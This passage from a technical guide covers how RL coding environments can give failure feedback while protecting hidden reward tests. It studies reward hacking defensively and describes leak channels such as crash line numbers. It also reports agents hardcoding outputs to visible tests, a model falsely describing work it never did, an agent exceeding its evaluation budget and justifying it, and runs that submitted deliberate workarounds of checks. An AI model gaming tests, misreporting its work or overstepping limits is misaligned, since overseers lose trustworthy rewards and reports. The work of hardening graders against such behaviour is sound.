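- In a survey of 1,245 students, 46% said they had spent at least an hour on errors that the fuzz test caught, and 19% said more than four hours.
- Students posted their code privately 86 times to ask for help, and the median wait for an instructor's reply was 2.3 hours.

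Sridhara and colleagues attribute the longer repair time both to the lack of detail and to the wider range of errors that random tests find. They also suggest a more informative version that compares the program's internal state with the correct solution's and shows where they first differ. The autograder would need a record of the correct states, which would reveal much more of the solution.

The researchers later ran 1,000 random games on students' saved programs and found that the first 100 would have missed 7.3% of the faulty programs. Game 546 exposed an error in how programs found the tens digit of a three-digit score, which almost no earlier game had triggered. Random tests of the median function would have the same weakness, because they would include many even-length lists but might never include an empty one unless the designer added it.

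### Feedback that names a feature or concept

A report can also direct students to the part of the task that needs work without identifying a test. *Nudging Student Learning Strategies Using Formative Feedback in Automatically Graded Assessments* (Zamprogno, Holmes and Baniassad, 2020) describes a trial of this in an earlier version of the same software engineering course. The autograder had listed every failed test by name, and students often worked on one test at a time and lost track of the specification. The researchers replaced the list with the number of tests passed in each of 14 groups, one group per feature.

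To sort the tests into groups, they broke one feature at a time in their own correct solution and noted which tests failed. For the median function, a designer could remove the averaging step, see the three even-length tests fail, and group them under "even-length lists". The policy would then read `even-length lists: 0 of 3` and `odd-length lists: 7 of 7`, and learn a lot about the fault without seeing the values in the tests.

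Grouping tests by feature can mislead students when a test needs several features. In an example from the course, a program passed three of the four tests for the "less than" operator. The fourth may have failed because it also used the "and" operator, which didn't work at all.

The 384 students who got grouped results did about as well as the 380 who had seen test names the term before. The median grade rose by one point and the average fell by one. Forum posts dropped from 3.0 to 2.2 per student, and requests for hints about a particular test disappeared. When asked what they did after a bad result, 146 of the 237 students who gave a usable answer said they examined their own tests, and 58 said they reread the specification. The researchers hadn't asked the earlier students this question, so the answers don't show whether the new reports changed anyone's habits.

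The same paper describes quizzes in a second-year course where students could retake a quiz but didn't get their marked answers back. They saw only messages such as "you need more work on" followed by the name of a skill. Most of the 258 students who described how they prepared for a retake didn't mention the messages, and many just rewatched the course videos. One student had retaken a quiz about four times without understanding what was wrong.

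Students in other courses have made similar complaints about terse feedback. In *Experiences with Test-Driven Elaborated Feedback for Teaching Introductory Programming*, Garcia-Dominguez and Beaumont (2025) surveyed students in two yearly cohorts of over 300 at Aston University. Nearly 90% of respondents agreed that automated feedback had helped them find problems, but some didn't know what to do with the shorter messages. Others had correct work fail because of irrelevant differences in the output.

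Weaver-Rosen and Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Coding Competency and Confidence to Prepare for Opportunity*, defend vague messages. In their engineering course at Texas A&M University, a failed test might report only that the student's code did not find the correct root of an equation. One student complained that "debugging multiple times ends up giving the same errors". The teachers reply that students have a list of equations to test their code on and can visit office hours. They want students to learn to debug, so they hide more of the tests as the course goes on and finally remove the autograder. Only six and ten of the 177 students answered the two surveys, too few to show whether this worked.

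### How far the comparison with students goes

Teachers and AI developers both want skills that last beyond the current task, but the strongest results here are marks on the same assignment students got feedback on. Hogg warns that higher grades don't necessarily mean deeper understanding, because students may rely on the autograder to find their errors. A developer can test this more easily than a teacher by giving the trained policy new tasks without feedback.

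Students get tired and may give up if an autograder's reports don't help. A policy can stop improving on a task if every attempt fails, because a binary reward then gives it no training signal. More detail can help in both cases by making an occasional success more likely.

Terse feedback also works better when students can get the missing details from other people. In most of these courses, students could ask classmates, teaching assistants or instructors for help, and many did. A policy usually has only the task text and the messages, so a report that was just detailed enough for a class might be too vague for a policy of similar ability.

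A teacher who suspects hardcoding can ask the student to explain the program. An environment can also prompt the model for an explanation, but that explanation may be wrong, like GPT-5.5's claim in *Building to the Test* about a library it had never built, so a developer would still have to read the code or run new tests.

Students normally do an assignment once, while a policy may attempt the same task hundreds of times in training. The closest classroom equivalent is a test suite that teachers reuse every term, since students can pass on what they learned about it to later students. Zamprogno and colleagues had built more than 300 tests over several years and found them easier to reuse after they stopped printing individual results. Training makes this leakage worse because the model's weights can also retain facts about the tests that no message described.

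## Giving detail without giving away the reward tests

Five techniques help an environment explain failures while protecting the tests that set the reward: separate test pools, fresh inputs, filtered output, descriptions of failures and limits on reports. An environment can combine them. After each submission, it runs the visible tests, writes a message about one failure and counts that message toward a limit. When the attempt ends, it runs the final program on hidden inputs and computes the reward.

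### Separate pools for messages and rewards

The designer divides the test suite in two. Visible tests produce detailed messages, and hidden tests set the reward, either alone or together with the visible ones, as in *RLEF*.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why long tasks need visible tests. The benchmark has 20 large projects, such as building a C compiler in Rust, and agents get two to ten hours for each. If every test were hidden, the instructions might have to be over-specific, because agents would lack the feedback engineers normally get as they work. Most tasks therefore include visible checks that agents can run freely, while stricter hidden checks set the score. A few have no visible tests because the output format is explicit enough for agents to check their own work.

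The two pools should cover the same rules with different cases. For the median function, a designer could show a test with four numbers and hide tests with six and eight. If all the even-length tests were hidden, no message would point to the bug. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) follows a similar rule when testing prompts for AI agents, showing the main test of each decision and hiding its variations.

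Code that passes the visible tests can still fail hidden ones. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had five models write Python code for 31 security-sensitive tasks. The hidden tests used different kinds of attack from the visible ones. For example, one program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but mishandled addresses with encoded delimiters in the hidden tests. The table covers 465 runs in each condition.

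| What the model read | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| task only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| task and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| task, then the output of every failed test | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| task, then up to two failures in a fixed format | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

The failure rate was highest when the model had read the visible tests in advance, but the number of programs that passed both the visible and hidden tests also rose, from 201 to 316. Some of the extra failures on the hidden tests may come from weaker programs that would otherwise have failed the visible tests too. The study doesn't count hardcoded programs, so it can't show how much fitting to the visible tests contributed.

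Separate pools can't help a policy repair a fault that no visible test exposes. On one set of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash read the visible tests and then wrote 55 programs, all of which passed them, so it received no feedback. Ten failed a hidden test. (The paper's text gives five, but its results show 81.8% passing, which leaves ten.) More attempts would not have helped, because there was no failure to report.

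The split also fails if the policy can reach the hidden tests. Rehan keeps them in storage that the agent's container never mounts, makes the visible tests read-only, and runs the hidden tests in a separate container after the agent finishes. Liang and colleagues also search every prompt and message for names, descriptions and text strings from the hidden tests.

Hidden tests need checking too, because a policy can't honestly satisfy a requirement that appears nowhere else. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web service asked to delete something that doesn't exist. The service could report an error or treat the deletion as already done. If the specification doesn't settle which is correct, the tests should accept either response. A reviewing agent rejected 113 proposed tests, most often because they overinterpreted the task or lacked support in the specification.

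Finally, the hidden tests have to affect the reward. In the coding experiments of *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), the public tests supply both the messages and the reward, while private tests only help measure the results. This setup can reveal hardcoding but doesn't discourage it.

### Fresh inputs for every attempt

An input generator and a trusted solution can replace a fixed list of hidden tests. To test a median function, the generator could pick a length and fill a list with random whole numbers from 1 to 100. A list of four such numbers would have a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering a special case for `[1, 2, 3, 10]`.

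*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes how to produce input generators for many programming problems. A language model reads the problem and one verified human solution, then writes separate functions to generate edge cases, large inputs, small inputs and sample inputs. Each call returns a new random input. The expected outputs are the ones that human solutions agree on, because models tend to write unreliable ones.

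A second model can also aim new tests at a particular program. In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test-writing model reads each program and proposes five function calls with their answers. The environment runs the calls on a trusted solution, corrects wrong answers, and discards calls that crash or repeat. The test writer earns more reward when the program fails. Suppose a median function averages the middle values only in lists of two or four numbers. A test writer that detected this could try a list of six, whereas a random generator might be restricted to short lists.

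Wang and colleagues also store the tests that programs fail and keep using them until a program passes. This prevents old bugs from returning, but it gives the policy more chances to learn the answers to those tests through the reward. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models trained this way matched or beat versions trained on human-annotated tests.

It is fairer to draw one hidden batch of inputs for each GRPO group and discard it after the update. If every attempt faced different inputs, a weak program could outscore better ones by drawing easy inputs. Visible inputs should stay the same throughout an attempt, because the policy has to rerun a failed test to see whether its repair worked.

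Fresh inputs are hard to grade when a task has several correct answers, because comparing a program's output with that of one trusted solution would reject other valid answers. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one correct answer. Its method keeps an input only if two trusted solutions return identical outputs. A program that checks whether an answer is valid would make the discarded inputs usable too, but someone has to write that program correctly.

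Many repository tasks have no simple input to randomize, because a test may depend on a database, several files and a sequence of earlier actions. Randomizing inputs also can't hide an expected result that never changes, such as `median([])` having to return `None`.

### Filtering the test output

If hidden tests set the reward, the environment can usually show everything about the visible tests. Filtering failure details matters when the same tests have to supply both the messages and the reward, or when the designer suspects that the visible and hidden tests overlap.

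Most existing filters shorten the output but don't hide answers. *WatchPoint* (2026) removes color codes, repeated messages and the testing framework's own function calls, then cuts the text to 3,000 characters, but it keeps the expected and received values. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* limits tracebacks to three calls inside the policy's program and shows at most two wrong answers, again with their values. When a program crashes, the environment used by Hübotter and colleagues prints only the calls in the solution file, but it also shows the last input.

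The environment should hide the values by building a new message from a few approved fields. Deleting parts of the original text is riskier because pytest prints the same values in several places. In the pseudocode below, `submitted` is a saved copy of the policy's program, and each test has a requirement that its author wrote in advance.

```python
def message(failures, submitted):
    if not failures:
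        return "No visible test failed"
    test = failures[0]                      # one failure, not all
    kind = test.error_type
    if kind not in BUILT_IN_ERRORS:
        kind = "other error"
    text = ["Test failed: " + kind]
    own = [f for f in test.frames if f.file == "solution.py"]
    for f in own[-3:]:
        text.append(f"line {f.line}: {submitted[f.line]}")
    text.append("Requirement: " + test.requirement)
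    return "\n".join(text)
```

For the failed test on `[1, 2, 3, 10]`, the traceback contains no calls in `solution.py`, so the filter returns:

```
Test failed: AssertionError
Requirement: for an even-length list, average the two middle elements
```

The test's source, its path, the input and both values are gone. For the crash on an empty list, the filter keeps the faulty line:

```
Test failed: IndexError
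line 3: return xs[len(xs) // 2]
Requirement: return None for an empty list
```

The filter drops the error's message because a program can put its input there, for example with `raise ValueError(xs)`. It must drop printed output for the same reason. A program could also name a new type of error after its input, so the filter accepts only built-in error names. It quotes code from the saved copy of the program because a running program might overwrite its own file.

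The line number is the one remaining leak. A program can crash on a different line for each possible value of a hidden number, so one submission can reveal any number from 1 to 16. This filter is therefore unsafe for hidden tests that the policy can run repeatedly. For those tests, the environment should report no more than a verdict.

Showing one failure at a time also limits how many tests the policy can copy. In the study by Liang and colleagues, overall success rates on a set of 110 runs were the same whether the feedback showed one random failure, all failures, or up to two failures in the fixed format. Only 21 of those runs needed a revision, so this is weak evidence that one failure is enough.

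Across all 465 runs, the fixed format led to 80 repaired programs and the raw output led to 83. In a direct comparison of final programs, each won six times and they tied 453 times. These results suggest that selecting and shortening output does little harm. They don't measure the effect of removing values, because the fixed format still included the end of the observed failure, which might have contained some.

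### Describing the failure

Once the filter has removed the values, a failed assertion needs a description to be useful. The simplest description is the requirement attached to the test. For a longer program, it can include what the test was doing. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) turns a failed browser test into a short report with the feature, the step that failed, what was on the page and the steps already completed. In its login example, the form had email and password fields but no submit button.

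*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps if the writer of such descriptions has seen the grading requirements. On reasoning tasks unrelated to coding, five models revised answers that had failed some of these requirements. When a critic wrote feedback without seeing the requirements, the models fixed 37% of the failures, no better than with independent retries. When the critic had seen the requirements, the models fixed 74%.

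A language model that writes a failure description from a hidden test may include the expected value or explain the exact case. Searching the description for strings from the test would catch a copied number but could miss a paraphrase such as "the answer is halfway between two and three". It is safer to use a fixed set of descriptions written before anyone draws the hidden inputs.

The environment can also find a counterexample without using the reward tests. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built a system called FALCON that does this for security faults:

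1. A model reads the task and the program and writes scripts that attack the program. It can't read the benchmark's tests and doesn't specify expected results.
2. The system rejects scripts that replace the function under attack or perform the dangerous operation themselves. In one set of experiments, it rejected 11% of them.
3. The remaining scripts run in a sandbox, which records what the program does.
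4. Fixed rules look for crashes and security violations in the record, and a language model judges the unclear cases.
5. If there is a violation, the coding model gets the reason, the input and the execution trace.

The researchers compared four kinds of feedback on 119 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini wrote and revised the programs for up to five rounds, and the hidden tests covered both function and security. The table shows the change in percentage points between the first and last rounds.

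| Source of feedback | Programs the source judged secure | Programs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a program that scans source code for faults | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| model that judges the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| model that writes attacks with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The last two sources showed progress that the hidden tests did not confirm. In the last row, a model had to supply the expected results, so the mismatch fits the earlier evidence that models make many mistakes when they do this. FALCON avoids the problem because some security violations, such as reading a forbidden file, can be recognized without a correct answer to compare against.

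FALCON's gains were much smaller in real projects. On 186 repository tasks, it raised the share of patches that met the security standard by 3 to 5 percentage points. It also can't report weaknesses that its attacks don't trigger.

Ordinary programs sometimes have general properties that can serve the same purpose. For example, changing the sign of every number in a list should change the sign of its median. The faulty median function returns 8 for `[4, 7, 8, 20]` but −7 for `[-4, -7, -8, -20]`. The environment can report this inconsistency without a trusted solution. But a function that returned the mean would also satisfy the property, so this check can't catch every mistake.

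If no such property exists, a model can search for an input that breaks the program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) prompts a model to write a generator for one such input, and the prompts state that the model does not have to solve the problem. The environment could run a trusted solution on that input, show the policy the result and exclude the input from the reward tests.

Le, Jang and colleagues also used FALCON as a security reward in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 68.7% on held-out tasks, compared with 57.1% when the reward came from a source-code scanner. Each task kept the same set of attacks throughout training, and the researchers warn that the policy could specialize against those attacks. Writing new attacks periodically would reduce that risk but take more compute.

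### Limiting detailed reports

A budget limits how many reports an attempt can receive at each level of detail. The University of Maryland used release tokens to limit reports to students in this way, and an environment can do the same without the waiting time.

Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro build complete web services, with a tool it could call for a very terse report on hidden tests. The tool returned a pass or the stage that had failed, which was building the service, starting it or running the tests. With four possible results, each call reveals at most two bits about the tests. The model solved 7 of 56 tasks with the tool and 2 without it. In one run, it gave up after its ninth failure even though it had calls left.

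That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the information in the reports from the effect of being told to keep working. The tool also ran the same tests that set the final score. In training, it would be safer to run the tool on a separate pool of hidden tests, although a two-bit report gives the model little to copy.

The budget should cover reports, not every run of the program. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gave agents between 3 and 30 runs of their own code per problem, or unlimited runs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved substantially more problems as the limit rose. A policy learns nothing about the hidden tests by running its own code on its own inputs, so restricting those runs removes useful practice without protecting the tests.

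The environment has to enforce the limit itself, because an agent may not keep to it. An agent in *VeRO* (2026) noted that it had used nine evaluations from a budget of eight, then justified the extra one. Even when enforced, a limit on each attempt doesn't cap what the policy learns from reports over a whole training run.

### A procedure for choosing the level

The best level of detail depends on the model being trained. Yen and colleagues allowed five programs per coding task and compared attempts made after a bare failure notice with independent attempts. The notice changed the success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 percentage points, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 17 to 26 points. Across models and benchmarks, the gain from more independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback.

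Designers therefore need to measure both benefit and fitting with their own policy and tasks:

1. Collect tasks where the policy's first program failed, and save those programs. Start every feedback level from the same ones, as Liang and colleagues did, so that differences in the first attempt can't affect the comparison.
2. Let the policy revise each program at each level. Give resampling the same number of tokens, and use the visible tests to decide when to stop in both cases.
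3. Score the final programs on fresh tests that never appeared in a message or set a reward. The repair gain is the share of tasks solved with feedback minus the share solved by resampling.
4. Measure the held-out gap, with the fresh tests as the hidden ones. Compare it with the gap for resampling, because the fresh tests may simply be harder.
5. Reject levels that raise the gap too much. Among the rest, choose the one with the largest repair gain, or the one that reveals less if the difference could be chance.
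6. Train the policy briefly at the chosen level and the next most detailed one, then repeat the measurements on new tasks.

Suppose a designer has 200 short tasks on which the model's first program failed. The model solves 60 (30%) by resampling and 78 (39%) when the failure message includes the violated requirement, so the repair gain is 9 points. The programs written with those messages pass 71% of visible tests and 68% of fresh ones, so the held-out gap is 3 points. All numbers here and in the table below are invented to show the method. Each cell gives the repair gain followed by the held-out gap, in percentage points.

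| Feedback | Short algorithmic tasks | Repository repair | Long builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (resampling) | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 20 |
| verdict | −1, 2 | +1, 4 | +3, 21 |
| violated requirement | +9, 3 | +4, 5 | +11, 21 |
| one failed test with values | +12, 9 | +10, 6 | +18, 22 |
| all failed tests with tracebacks | +10, 19 | +11, 12 | +30, 23 |

A designer who allows the gap to be up to 3 points larger than with resampling would show the violated requirement for short tasks, one failed test for repository repair, and full tracebacks for long builds. The gap for long builds is large in every row, which suggests that it comes mostly from harder fresh tests rather than the feedback.

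On the short tasks, the model solved 84 when shown values and 78 when told the requirement, a difference of three points. If, for example, it solved 16 tasks only with the values and 10 only with the requirement, the difference of six could easily be due to chance. A designer who bases the reward only on hidden tests might still show the values, because the model would get no reward for writing special cases for the visible tests.

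Step 6 matters because training can change the ranking. Untrained models often ignore messages that they later learn to use, and they may also learn to copy values they initially ignored.

### Applying it to three kinds of task

**Short algorithmic tasks** usually have a trusted solution and simple inputs, so fresh hidden tests are easy to generate. The environment can also apply a direct version of the IOI's cheating criterion by rerunning every program on an equivalent set of tests. Earlier experiments found little benefit from showing values on contest problems, so stating the requirement and then resampling is a reasonable default.

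**Repository repair** rarely allows random inputs, but the environment can show the agent all of the project's existing tests and hide the ones that check the new behavior. The agent's own tests are a weak guide to whether its code will pass the hidden ones. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to projects in stages, and only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. The figure was 24.5% for stages that followed a failed one. One visible test for each new requirement would give the agent a more reliable check. An option to report a faulty test, which reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, also suits repository repair, where faulty tests are common.

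Long builds need more visible feedback than other tasks, and stronger hidden tests. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures they could attribute to the agent, so better local tests could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. But Zhao and colleagues found gaps of up to 100 points between visible and held-out test scores on projects of more than 25,000 lines, compared with at most 21 points on those under 10,000. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

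Visible tests for a long build can therefore cover each feature in detail, and hidden tests can check how the features work together. When a hidden test exposes a common fault, the designer can make that test visible, as Rehan recommends for agents in production, and write a new hidden test to replace it.

Hidden tests also need protection from agents that work for hours. Desai and colleagues found that in 10.2% of 1,300 runs, the agent submitted a deliberate way around the checks, although none of these submissions earned a reward. Their audit would have missed programs fitted to the visible tests, because these leave no obvious trace.

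The selection procedure takes a lot of compute when builds are long. Runs in *SWE-Marathon* averaged 27.2 million tokens. A designer can save several half-finished builds and continue copies of each at different feedback levels, so the first half doesn't have to be rerun for every level. With only a few builds, small differences between levels will be impossible to detect.
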